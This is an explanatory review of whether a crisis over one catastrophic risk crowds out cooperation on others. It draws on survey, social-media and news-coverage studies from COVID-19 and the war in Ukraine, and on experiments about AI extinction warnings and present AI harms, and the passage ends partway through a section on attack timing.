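# Does a major crisis crowd out cooperation on other catastrophic risks?

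## What does it mean for one crisis to crowd out work on another risk?

Catastrophic risks are dangers that could kill or impoverish people on a global scale. Researchers often use the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough threshold, and they usually include pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No country can deal with these dangers alone, so much of the work is international and takes place through treaties, shared funds, scientific panels and regular meetings of officials. The same foreign ministries and UN bodies often handle several of the dangers, and the same treasuries fund the work. A crisis over one danger can therefore change how much governments do about the others.

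Crowding out is a fall in effort on one risk caused by a crisis over another. (Economists use the phrase similarly, for government borrowing that displaces private investment.) It usually affects work on a neighbouring risk, meaning another catastrophic risk that depends on the same officials, budgets, institutions or diplomatic relations as the one in crisis. For example, drug-resistant infections are a neighbouring risk of a pandemic because the same health ministries and laboratories work on both.

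Crises can also lead governments to cooperate in ways they had previously refused. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on international AI rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore, and that an AI crisis could create that moment. They want governments to draft treaty texts now so that the texts are ready when the crisis comes.

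### A comparison with a world that did not happen

Crowding out is a causal claim. Testing it means comparing effort on the neighbouring risk after the crisis with the effort governments would have made had the crisis never occurred. No archive holds that figure, so researchers have to estimate it. What the archives do hold is effort before and effort after, and the gap between those two mixes a pair of quantities:

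fall from before to after = decline that was coming anyway + crowding out

Suppose a government spent 50 on asteroid monitoring last year and had already decided to spend 45 this year. Then an earthquake strikes, and the government spends 40. Spending fell by 10, but the earthquake caused only 5 of that drop. Comparing the two years can also hide crowding out. If the government had planned to raise spending to 60 and the earthquake kept it at 50, spending would be the same as last year even though the earthquake had crowded out 10.

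Researchers can estimate the missing figure from the trend before the crisis, or from a similar programme that the crisis did not affect. The most persuasive estimates come from natural experiments, which use an event outside the researchers' control to separate cause from coincidence.

### What a crisis can use up

A crisis can draw on public and media attention, money, officials' time, and trust between states.

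*The rise and fall of global health issues* (Smith, Shiffman and colleagues, 2021) builds on a sociological model in which each "arena", such as the news media or the aid system, has room for a limited number of issues at any time. The finite pool of attention is the hypothesis that attention to one threat reduces attention to others, whether or not worry changes. The finite pool of worry is a separate hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one threat means less about others.

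Money is easier to measure than attention, and easier to increase. A government can borrow, or donors can find extra funds, so a costly crisis does not necessarily reduce funding for other programmes.

Officials' time is harder to increase than funding. Few people know both the science of a danger and the procedures of a treaty body, and a ministry that suddenly needs twice as many of them cannot train them in a month. During a crisis, a program's budget can stay the same while the people who should be spending it work on something else, and funding records would not show this.

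A crisis can crowd out work on another risk by damaging trust between governments. If two governments quarrel over who caused a pandemic, or back opposite sides in a war, they may stop sharing data on unrelated dangers even though both have plenty of money and staff to continue. Trust can take years to recover, even if public attention returns to other risks soon after the emergency ends.

### Attention also fades without a rival

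The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, observed that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic issue for long, even when the problem is continuing and important. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. a pre-problem stage, when the problem exists but the public has not taken it up;
2. alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm;
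3. realisation of what significant progress would cost;
4. gradual decline of public interest;
5. a post-problem stage.

Downs's example was the environment, and polls from the following decade partly support him. *Environment an enduring concern*, Resources for the Future's review of those polls, reports that pollution had largely disappeared from people's answers when pollsters asked them to name the biggest problems, but support for environmental protection held up. Attention had fallen while concern persisted, which is a reason to measure the two separately.

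The cycle makes crowding out harder to detect. If interest in a danger was already in its fourth stage when a new crisis broke, it would have kept declining anyway, but an observer who looks only at the dates will blame the crisis. Downs did allow for competition between issues, since he thought a newer issue was usually gaining the public's attention by the time interest in the old one faded. But he thought interest faded mainly because people grew bored with the old issue or discouraged by the cost of solving it.

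*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which set out to test Downs's idea, reports that organisational activity peaks either during the period of greatest public concern or immediately after it. A crisis that cuts short public interest in another danger might therefore do more harm than the same crisis a few years later, when officials have already set up their response to that danger.

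### How a crisis can help

A crisis can help work on other risks if worry about one threat spreads to others, as the affect generalisation hypothesis proposes. Someone who has just lived through a pandemic, for example, may take a warning about a laboratory leak more seriously than before. This hypothesis directly competes with the finite pool of worry hypothesis.

Something like this may have happened in the press in 2020. Smith and colleagues compared news coverage of three long-standing health problems in 2019 and 2020, the first year of COVID-19. Articles mentioning coronavirus rose from about 1,200 to more than nine million. Yet coverage of HIV/AIDS rose by 41% and of diabetes by 26%, while coverage of Alzheimer's disease fell by 21%. Smith and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had both "crowding in" and "crowding out" effects. Diabetes makes COVID-19 more dangerous, so some of the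 extra diabetes articles may really have been about the pandemic. The study's article counts don't separate these out, which makes the rises weaker evidence of crowding in.

A crisis can also create a chance to pass stalled measures. Political scientists have two main, overlapping ideas about how this works.

The narrower idea is the focusing event, a sudden, visible, harmful event that puts a problem on the political agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in 1997. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster* that Birkland requires the event to be sudden and fairly rare, and to cause harm or reveal possible future harm. The harm must also fall on a definable place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at practically the same time. Their example is the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska.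 The US Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years, but after the accident it passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to spills.

Kingdon's broader theory describes policymaking as three streams that run more or less independently. The problem stream contains the problems that compete for policymakers' attention, and the policy stream contains the solutions that experts and officials have worked out. The politics stream includes the national mood and which party is in power. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, making large change possible. Policy entrepreneurs, in Kingdon's terms, are the people who use these windows to join the streams.

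The financial crisis of 2007–08 fits the scheme well. The problem was failing banks. Part of the solution already existed in the Basel committee's international rules on bank capital and a small coordinating body called the Financial Stability Forum. The politics were favourable because the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, wanted to be seen acting together. In 2009 they turned the forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board, and the stricter Basel III capital rules followed.

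Both ideas are easy to apply after the fact. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count more than 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book and report a common complaint that researchers use his terms without sharing his definitions. Saying that a crisis "opened a window" is of little use unless the writer names the problem, the solution and the politics involved.

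Kingdon also wrote that disasters can "simply bowl over everything standing in the way of prominence on the agenda". He was explaining how a problem rises, but some of what stands in the way is work on other dangers. An event that creates an opportunity to act on one problem may therefore also displace work on others.

A crisis might instead open a policy window for a related problem. *How Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Increase Salience of Intimate Partner Violence* uses Kingdon's multiple streams framework to examine whether the pandemic put violence between partners on the political agenda. The two problems were directly linked because lockdowns shut victims in with their abusers. A risk with no such link to the crisis is probably less likely to get a policy window.

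A long crisis such as COVID-19 may be the worst kind for work on other risks, because it can occupy officials for years without the shared moment of alarm that helped to break the deadlock over oil spills. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 does not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, since it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, and it was not confined to one place. The pandemic had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the American press, but by early 2021 the researchers saw little sign of lessons that governments could apply to similar hazards.

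### A fund with five risks

How much a crisis crowds out other work depends heavily on where the money for the crisis comes from. Suppose a fund spends 100 a year on five risks, 20 on each. A new crisis costs 30, and any cuts fall equally on the five.

| What happens to the fund | Total | Spent on the crisis | Left for the five risks | Each risk gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
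| The total stays fixed | 100 | 30 | 70 | 14 |
| Donors add 30 of new money | 130 | 30 | 100 | 20 |
| The total shrinks to 90 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 12 |

The crisis costs the same in every row, but the loss to each risk ranges from 0 to 8. In the last row, the crisis also makes donors poorer, as a war or a pandemic can when it sets off a recession. If the crisis caused the total to shrink to 90, all 8 is crowding out. If donors had already decided on 90 before the crisis, each risk would have received 18 without it, so crowding out is 6.

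Cuts are seldom equal in practice. Suppose the total stays at 100 and contracts guarantee two of the five risks 20 each. The other three then share 30 and get 10 each, half of what they had. The average across all five would still be 14, which would hide the larger cuts to those three.

Funding for real emergencies tends to combine new money with money taken from other work. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, that 28 donors allocated $12 billion to the COVID-19 response in developing countries in 2020. About $7 billion of it was new or came from outside normal budgets, and they treat the other $5 billion as money that donors moved from elsewhere. In the same proportions, the invented fund would receive 17.5 of new money and take 12.5 from its five risks. Each risk would lose 2.5 and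 keep 17.5, a loss less than half as large as under a fixed total. The eventual loss may be larger, because governments that borrow for an emergency sometimes cut other programmes later to repay the debt.

### Why single cases mislead

Discussions of this subject rely heavily on a few famous events, such as the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, after which governments agreed to new nuclear safety conventions. Crises that led to no agreement are easier to overlook. Theories of policymaking may add to this bias towards crises that brought change. Boin and 't Hart, who study crisis management, observe that the most-cited accounts routinely treat crises as game changers. Birkland was more careful and spoke of "potential" focusing events, because many disasters set off a burst of coverage but no change in policy. DeLeo and colleagues give school shootings in the United States as an example. They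 also cite research in which single events tend not to create openings for policy change, while repeated experience of the same problem does.

The remedy is to start from a list of events rather than a list of successes. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* uses two centuries of Swiss flood policy to test whether high media and parliamentary attention were conditions for a flood to change policy. In this design, floods that did not change policy also count as evidence. Memory can distort the case for crowding out in much the same way, because a programme that collapsed during an emergency makes a better story than one that carried on as usual.

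Several causes also act at once. Smith and colleagues found that the number of newly registered HIV/AIDS trials without industry funding fell by 18% between 2019 and 2020, from 382 to 315. Some scientists surely turned to COVID-19, but lockdowns also closed clinics and kept volunteers at home. A drop caused by lockdowns still counts as crowding out, because the pandemic produced it, but a protected HIV budget would not have prevented it. Part of the drop may have had nothing to do with the pandemic. Industry-funded HIV/AIDS trials rose from 74 to 87 over the same period, and Smith and colleagues accept that some of the changes they recorded probably had other causes, such as new scientific discoveries. With data from only one year before and one year after, they could not determine how much each cause contributed.

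For catastrophic risks, the most important confusion is between how a crisis affects work on its own risk and how it affects work on other risks. Wilkinson and colleagues support their case for crisis-driven AI governance with Chernobyl, the financial crisis, and WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that locked computers and demanded ransom. In their account, a nuclear accident led to nuclear safety rules, a banking collapse to banking rules, and a cyberattack to stronger cybersecurity agencies. These are reasonable precedents for how an AI crisis might affect AI governance, but they don't show how it would affect work on pandemics, or whether a war would help or stall negotiations over AI. The financial crisis could have led to the creation of the Financial Stability Board and also slowed the climate talks in the same year, so the Board's creation is not evidence that the talks were unaffected.

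## Does public worry about one danger fall when another rises?

Politicians have less reason to spend time and money on a danger once voters stop worrying about it, so a crisis might crowd out work on other risks by changing what the public fears. In the 1990s Elke Weber, a psychologist at Princeton University, proposed the finite pool of worry, the idea that worry about one danger falls when worry about another rises, to explain changes in concern about the environment. Early evidence fitted this idea. Argentine farmers became less concerned about politics as they became more concerned about the climate, as Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) recount in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*. After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident in Japan, people became more anxious about some hazards and less anxious about global warming and chemical food additives, according to research that Gregersen, Doran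 and colleagues (2022) cite in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*. Other researchers reported lower concern about climate change after the 2008 recession.

COVID-19 allowed a much better test. It arrived suddenly, frightened people in nearly every country, and had little to do with the climate.

### What the hypotheses predict

Researchers usually weigh the finite pool of worry against two other hypotheses, the finite pool of attention and affect generalisation. Suppose a pandemic breaks out and people begin to worry about it. The hypotheses differ on what happens to an older threat such as climate change:

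| Hypothesis | Worry about climate change | Attention to climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | falls | no separate prediction |
| Finite pool of attention | no prediction | falls |
| Affect generalisation | rises | no prediction |

When another danger rises, people can pay less attention to a threat but worry about it more, so the finite pool of attention and affect generalisation hypotheses can both be true.

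Other events can also shift average worry during a crisis, so comparing changes in individuals' worry is a stricter test. If the pool of worry is finite, the people who became most worried about the virus should also have lost the most worry about the climate. Checking this requires surveying the same people at least twice. A single survey tends to support affect generalisation even if it is wrong, because anxious people score higher than relaxed people on every question about worry.

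### Climate worry during COVID-19

*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly, and answers to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans rose very slightly. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. For the UK itself, the figures were 42% and 43%.

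The 14 months between the surveys also included school strikes over the climate and wildfires in Australia, which might have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues found no significant link between hearing about these events and a change in perceived seriousness, so that explanation looks unlikely. A bigger limitation is that seriousness is a judgement, and someone can consider a danger very serious without feeling worried about it. Evensen and colleagues called for further research with more emotional measures.

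In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) combined surveys about worry in the United States, Italy and China with tweets and news articles. The team's early poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), lists about 20,000 survey responses, 15,000 of them from repeated surveys between December 2019 and August 2020. As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. People who became more worried about the virus also tended to worry more about the climate, the reverse of what a finite pool predicts. Some respondents saw the two threats as related, but this only partly explained the pattern.

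Norway at first looks like a counterexample. Gregersen and colleagues asked 7,998 members of a national panel how worried they were about climate change, in January 2020 and a year later. Worry fell by a small but statistically significant amount. The average for all respondents in each year, including those who took part only once, fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

The individual answers don't fit the hypothesis, however. In a subsample of 2,065 people, worry about the climate had not fallen more among those who were more worried about infection. The decline was also concentrated among people born before 1980, although younger people worried about the virus about as much as most older ones. Something other than fear of infection probably caused the fall. But deaths in Norway stayed relatively low and few people were very worried about catching the virus, so there may not have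 been enough new worry to displace worry about the climate. The questions about infection also didn't cover worry about jobs and money.

Evidence from the rest of Europe suggests affect generalisation, in which worry about one danger spreads to others. *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston et al., 2024) used nationally representative surveys from 28 countries. Concern about climate change rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, including a slight rise between 2020 and 2021. People who feared COVID-19 more also worried more about the climate.

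Both findings are weaker than they look. If concern had been climbing quickly before the pandemic, a slight rise in 2020–21 could mean that the pandemic held it back. The link between the two fears may exist partly because anxious people worry about everything. *Fear of COVID-19 reinforces climate change beliefs* (Stefkovics and Hortay, 2022) also reports deeper climate concern in countries with stricter pandemic measures, which is harder to explain by personality, but those countries may have differed from the others in many other ways.

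On balance, the surveys suggest that the pandemic did not greatly reduce worry about the climate. They are weaker evidence that it increased that worry, because only the repeated interviews by Sisco and colleagues address the possibility that anxious people worry more about both.

### Attention to the climate fell steeply

The evidence on attention is much more consistent. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year to February 2020 to 0.064% between March and August 2020, even though the survey respondents considered climate change about as serious as before.

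In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found an even larger drop on Facebook. They analysed every link that American users shared between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80% as COVID-19 spread in the spring. It rebounded briefly in the autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then dropped again. The rebound suggests that a threat can regain attention during another crisis if it causes newsworthy events, though perhaps not for long.

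In the poster by Sisco and colleagues, higher attention to COVID-19 was associated with lower attention to climate change and terrorism, which were unrelated to the pandemic. It was also associated with higher attention to the economy and unemployment, which the pandemic had made worse.

Social media posts are a more controversial measure of worry. The political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh used them in an analysis of nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021, described in Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). As COVID-19 cases and deaths increased, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and the remaining tweets contained less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh interpret this as support for the finite pool of worry hypothesis.

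A later analysis, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), extends the data to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It scores the emotion in each tweet with three standard word lists and controls for climate media coverage, hurricanes, wildfires, and political events such as the 2020 US election. Fear and anxiety in climate tweets still fell during COVID-19 surges. The relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

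These measurements are careful, but a change in who was tweeting could produce the same result. Suppose frightened members of the public post half of all climate tweets and calm professionals post the other half. If the frightened people switch to tweeting about the virus, the average climate tweet becomes calmer, even though nobody has become less worried about the climate. Surveys that question the same people repeatedly avoid this problem, so they deserve more weight as evidence about worry. The tweets are better evidence about attention, and they suggest that the effect of even a very large crisis may wear off within a couple of years.

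### Why two British surveys disagreed

The British Election Study surveyed its own large panel of voters in June 2020, the same month as the second survey by Evensen and colleagues. *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) compared the panel's answers with those from November 2019 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

On one question, people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (economic growth should have full priority) to 10 (the environment should), and the average moved about a quarter of a point towards growth. On another, the share of people who named the climate or the environment as the most important issue facing the country fell by about one percentage point. Beiser-McGrath describes these changes as a decline in concern, but both questions measure priorities, and a person can rank climate change lower without becoming less worried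 about it.

An invented respondent shows how this works:

| | Before the pandemic | During the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about climate change (0–10) | 7 | 7 |
| Worry about disease (0–10) | 2 | 9 |
| Most important issue | climate change | disease |
| Minutes a week reading about climate change | 40 | 10 |

If researchers asked this person how much they worried about climate change, they would find no change. Asking for the most important issue would suggest that climate change had lost ground, and tracking what the person read would suggest that attention to it had collapsed. Disease would have ranked first even if the pandemic had raised the person's climate worry from 7 to 8. Only one issue can rank first, so a new emergency will tend to push others down whether or not people have a finite pool of worry.

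Priorities still matter for crowding out, because a government short of money has to rank its problems. It may care more about which problem voters put first than about how much they worry about lower-ranked ones. The results also suggest that economic fear shifts priorities towards growth more than fear of disease does. The shift was strong among people who had not worried about the cost of living before the pandemic but had since become very worried about it.

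*Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?* reports a similar result from a smaller Belgian panel of 634 parents, surveyed in September 2019 and June 2020. On average, their environmental attitudes hardly changed. Attitudes weakened among parents who wanted to postpone green measures to save the economy, and strengthened among those who opposed postponing them. The priority parents gave to health had no clear effect. The researchers asked about these priorities only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether the pandemic had created them or the parents already held them.

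The same difference in measures helps explain why later polls seem to conflict. Eichhorn and Grabbe (2025) compared answers from nearly 8,000 people in five EU countries in 2024 with responses from 2020. Their policy brief for the research institute Bruegel, *Europeans still want climate action, but don't trust governments to deliver*, reports no significant change in underlying concern about climate change. Yet Trindade Pereira's Euronews article, *Still supportive but increasingly sceptical* (2025), reported that economic security and international conflict were becoming more important than climate policy in five EU countries over the same years.

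Worldwide polling shows a similar fall in climate change's rank. *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips* (Collins, 2025) reports a survey of 40,000 people in 50 countries, in which 52% put war among their top three concerns and 31% put climate change there. In the countries also surveyed in 2022, the gap between the leading concern and climate change widened from 12 points to 16. Neither poll can show how much of the fall war caused, since prices and politics changed too.

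People often rank a danger lower among their concerns during a crisis over something else, but not always. Researchers at Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania compared European surveys from 2010 and 2020, a period that included a financial crisis, a migration crisis and the start of the pandemic. According to the university's article, *Europeans are increasingly worried about climate change*, health was the top concern by 2020, but the environment had also moved up and overtaken some other issues. Apparently, a long rise in concern about one danger can outweigh the effect of several crises over others.

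### The war in Ukraine

War might reduce worry about other dangers more than a virus does, because the threat is more violent and the enemy is visible. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025) used surveys of 27,000 people across the EU, the first in January 2022, just before the full-scale Russian invasion, and the second that autumn. Worry about climate change rose in 19 of the 27 countries, stayed level in eight and fell in none. It rose slightly less in countries closer to the fighting, as one would expect if worrying about the war left people there less able to worry about the climate. However, the summer between the surveys was Europe's hottest on record at the time, so the heat may have caused much of the rise.

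Błaszczyk and Dyczek found that Ukrainians who said the war had affected them most were also more likely to be highly worried about climate-related weather. In September and October 2023, a Kyiv polling institute telephoned 2,014 adults in government-controlled Ukraine. It asked how much the war had affected their lives, from 0 to 10, and how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather related to climate change in the next three years. Just over half gave the war a 10, and 56% of them were highly worried about the weather, compared with 44% of those who answered between 0 and 5. After adjustment for age, gender, region and type of settlement, the odds of high rather than low worry were 2.35 times as high in the first group as in the second.

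Błaszczyk and Dyczek take this as support for affect generalisation. The result is striking, because a war at home should exhaust a person's capacity for worry if anything could. But it comes from a single survey with no pre-war answers for comparison. People who had answered between 6 and 9 were no more worried than the least affected group, with 40% highly worried. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that only very severe experiences sensitise people to other threats. Alternatively, some people may choose the top of any scale. The wording also matters, because a family that has lost its heating to missile strikes has good reason to fear a cold winter without necessarily fearing global warming in general.

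By contrast, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, cites research in which worry about climate change falls during armed conflict. The review calls the overall evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

### Air pollution in Nanjing

Most of this research concerns climate change, which many people experience mainly through the news. Air pollution is easier to see and feel. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared a survey of 508 adults in Nanjing, China, from 2018–19 with one of 500 adults from 2022. Respondents rated how frightening smog was, how badly it would affect their health and whether it could be fatal. In 2022, these ratings were significantly lower, and people accepted higher levels of fine particles in the air.

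The air had become cleaner and trust in the government's ability to control pollution had risen, and either change could have reduced fear. But neither people's estimated exposure nor their trust predicted how risky they thought pollution was. Liu and colleagues conclude that the pandemic probably lowered concern more directly. The finite pool of worry hypothesis predicts such a fall in concern.

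This is among the better evidence for the hypothesis, but it has a large gap because the analysis represents COVID-19 only by the year of the survey. It cannot show whether the people most worried about the virus were the least worried about smog, and anything else that changed in Nanjing over those three or four years could have contributed to the result. The surveys also reached different people, the first face to face and the second online. Liu and colleagues checked that the questions worked similarly in both surveys and adjusted for differences between the samples. They describe the result as an association.

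The World Risk Poll asked people in more than 100 countries to name the greatest risk to their safety in daily life. The share naming a health risk rose from 14.7% in 2019 to 19.6% in 2021, while the share naming pollution fell from 0.62% to 0.38%. Each person could give only one answer, so these figures, like the British ones, show a change in priorities.

### Do warnings about AI catastrophe distract from present harms?

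People in AI policy have had a similar dispute since 2023. Critics say warnings that AI could wipe out humanity distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three 2024 experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons.

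Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions, or none. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its present harms and a third about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in a single style so that the headlines differed mainly in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

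Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effects on present harms were mixed:

- In the first experiment, with 3,000 people, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale.
- In the second, also with 3,000 people, they lowered ratings of how much present harms would matter, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons.
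- In the third, with 4,800 people, none of the effects on present harms was significant after the same correction.

One experiment found weak evidence of distraction, but a larger one did not reproduce it. In the third experiment, participants also considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Reading five headlines is very different from living through a crisis. A serious AI incident could dominate the news for weeks and threaten people's jobs or safety, and the studies of COVID-19 suggest that economic fear shifts priorities most. The questionnaire also drew participants' attention to present harms by asking about them. Without that prompt, a crisis could reduce attention to present harms in a way this design would miss. And because both dangers came from the same technology, a warning about one may make the other more believable, which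 wouldn't necessarily happen between AI and pandemics.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Events in 2023 offer a rough check. Warnings that AI could cause human extinction received heavy coverage that spring. In August the Ford Foundation, a major funder of work on AI's present harms, granted $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant to the group was $0.57 million over five years. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

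The UK's international AI summit in November 2023 devoted three of its four round tables on risk to subjects connected with catastrophe. International meetings may focus on such dangers anyway, because governments can deal with many present harms through their own laws. This evidence doesn't settle whether warnings about catastrophe drew attention away from present harms, since interest in every aspect of AI was growing in 2023. Funding for work on present harms might have grown faster without the warnings.

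### From public opinion to what states do

Even a clear fall in public worry would affect international cooperation only indirectly. Voters would have to demand less action, politicians would have to notice and respond, and negotiators would have to offer less to other governments, which answer to their own voters.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether other crises reduce support for climate policy. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with messages about the climate alone. In another, the war in Ukraine did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action.

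Public concern does not reliably lead to government action. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?* cites evidence that governments are more likely to adopt strong climate policies when they believe citizens care. But it notes that gun control, immigration and climate change have repeatedly received attention in the United States with little or no change in policy.

Public worry about climate change may be a poor guide to worry about less familiar dangers. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, citing earlier research that found attitudes grow more stable as people become familiar with a subject. Few people have thought as long about engineered pandemics or advanced AI, so a crisis elsewhere might shift their opinions more easily. But specialists do much of the international work on these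 risks with little public pressure behind them, so a fall in public worry might affect that work less.

American public opinion and international diplomacy diverged on the environment in the 1970s. In 1972 the UN conference on the environment in Stockholm declared that concern for the global environment should dominate the political agenda in the years ahead. An economic crisis that began the next year quickly pushed the environment off the global agenda, and it returned only with the UN's Brundtland report in 1987. American support for environmental protection nevertheless held up during the crisis, according to the polls that Resources for the Future reviewed.

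## Do governments act less on a problem when other news fills the agenda?

In 2020 public attention to climate change fell much further than worry about it, which fits the finite pool of attention hypothesis. That loss of attention matters for cooperation only if governments also do less when a problem drops out of the news. A correlation between news coverage and government action would not show that they do. Serious problems attract both reporters and officials, so coverage and action would rise together even if coverage had no influence. Officials also sometimes alert the press to a problem because they already plan to act on it. To test the effect of coverage fairly, researchers need an event that pushes a problem out of the news without changing the problem itself.

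### Disaster relief during the Olympics

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied whether the US government gave relief after each of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They used the Olympic Games and other big stories to identify times when other news filled the agenda.

Two Indian storms illustrate the idea. In May 1999, a storm reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting extensively but ignored the storm, and its victims got no US relief. About a year earlier, a storm that killed 250 people struck when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which made relief available.

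The ambassador usually decided whether to make such a declaration. Without one, the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, generally the first US agency to reach a disaster, could not help. For most of the period, the declaration itself released at most $25,000, but other agencies tended to follow with their own aid. In 2002, they spent an average of four dollars for each dollar the office spent. Over the whole period, the office responded to 19% of the disasters, and the evening news covered about 10%.

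Eisensee and Strömberg measured competing news by the dates of the Olympics and by "news pressure", the number of minutes the evening news spent on its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. On the day of O.J. Simpson's acquittal in 1995, for example, those items filled an average of 16.5 minutes of the half-hour broadcasts.

The Olympics don't affect how severe a disaster is, so if victims are less likely to get relief during the Games, a difference in need is an unlikely explanation. Storms and sporting events are both seasonal, so Eisensee and Strömberg adjusted for the month and year, as well as for the country and type of disaster. They also checked that neither measure of competing news was related to the number of people a disaster killed or affected.

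| Competing news | Change in chance of TV coverage | Change in chance of US relief |
|---|---|---|
| Olympics under way | −5 percentage points | −6 percentage points |
| 2.4 more minutes on the top three items | −4 percentage points | −3 percentage points |

If competing news affects relief only by removing coverage, dividing the fall in relief by the fall in coverage gives how much news coverage raises the probability of relief. The result is 74 percentage points using news pressure and 110 using the Olympics. A probability cannot rise by more than 100 points, so either the Olympics estimate is imprecise or the Games also reduced relief in some other way. Using both measures and adjusting for severity, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate an effect of 68 points, with a large standard error of 25.

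That estimate applies only to disasters that would make the news in a quiet period but not in a busy one. The average effect of coverage across all disasters is probably no more than 16 points, because for many disasters coverage would not change whether they received relief.

The model also gives the number of extra deaths needed to offset crowded news. The chance of relief rises by 0.0442 for each unit of the natural logarithm of deaths, or about ten percentage points for a tenfold increase. It falls by 0.0078 for each extra minute of news pressure. The busiest and quietest periods were 9.77 minutes apart, so:

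ratio of deaths = e^(0.0078 × 9.77 ÷ 0.0442) ≈ 5.6

A disaster that killed 100 people when there was the least other news had the same chance of relief as one that killed 560 when there was the most. During the Olympics, a disaster had to kill about three times as many people as on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

Two checks by Eisensee and Strömberg suggest that big stories affect relief through television coverage rather than by distracting officials. When they dropped the four most politically charged Summer Games, the link between the Olympics and relief was just as strong. When they removed the third of observations with the highest news pressure in each year, the estimated effect of coverage hardly changed, though it became much less precise. The remaining comparison was mostly between quiet and moderately busy periods, and an ambassador is unlikely to declare more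 disasters just because there is little news.

The Olympics take up airtime but occupy few officials, so the study is good evidence about the effect of news coverage but poor evidence about the full effect of a crisis. A war or pandemic fills the news and also takes up ministers' time, so it could displace more work than the Games did.

Slow dangers are especially unlikely to make the news. To have the same chance of coverage, a food shortage had to kill about 39,000 times as many people as a volcano. But the networks were about seven percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. A crisis may therefore draw coverage to similar dangers, even as it displaces news of others.

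### Acting while the news is busy

Other major news can also make it easier for a government to do something unpopular. Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *Attack when the World is not Watching?*, tested this by studying the timing of Israeli and Palestinian attacks. Israel depends on American support, which can weaken when American television shows pictures of civilian victims.

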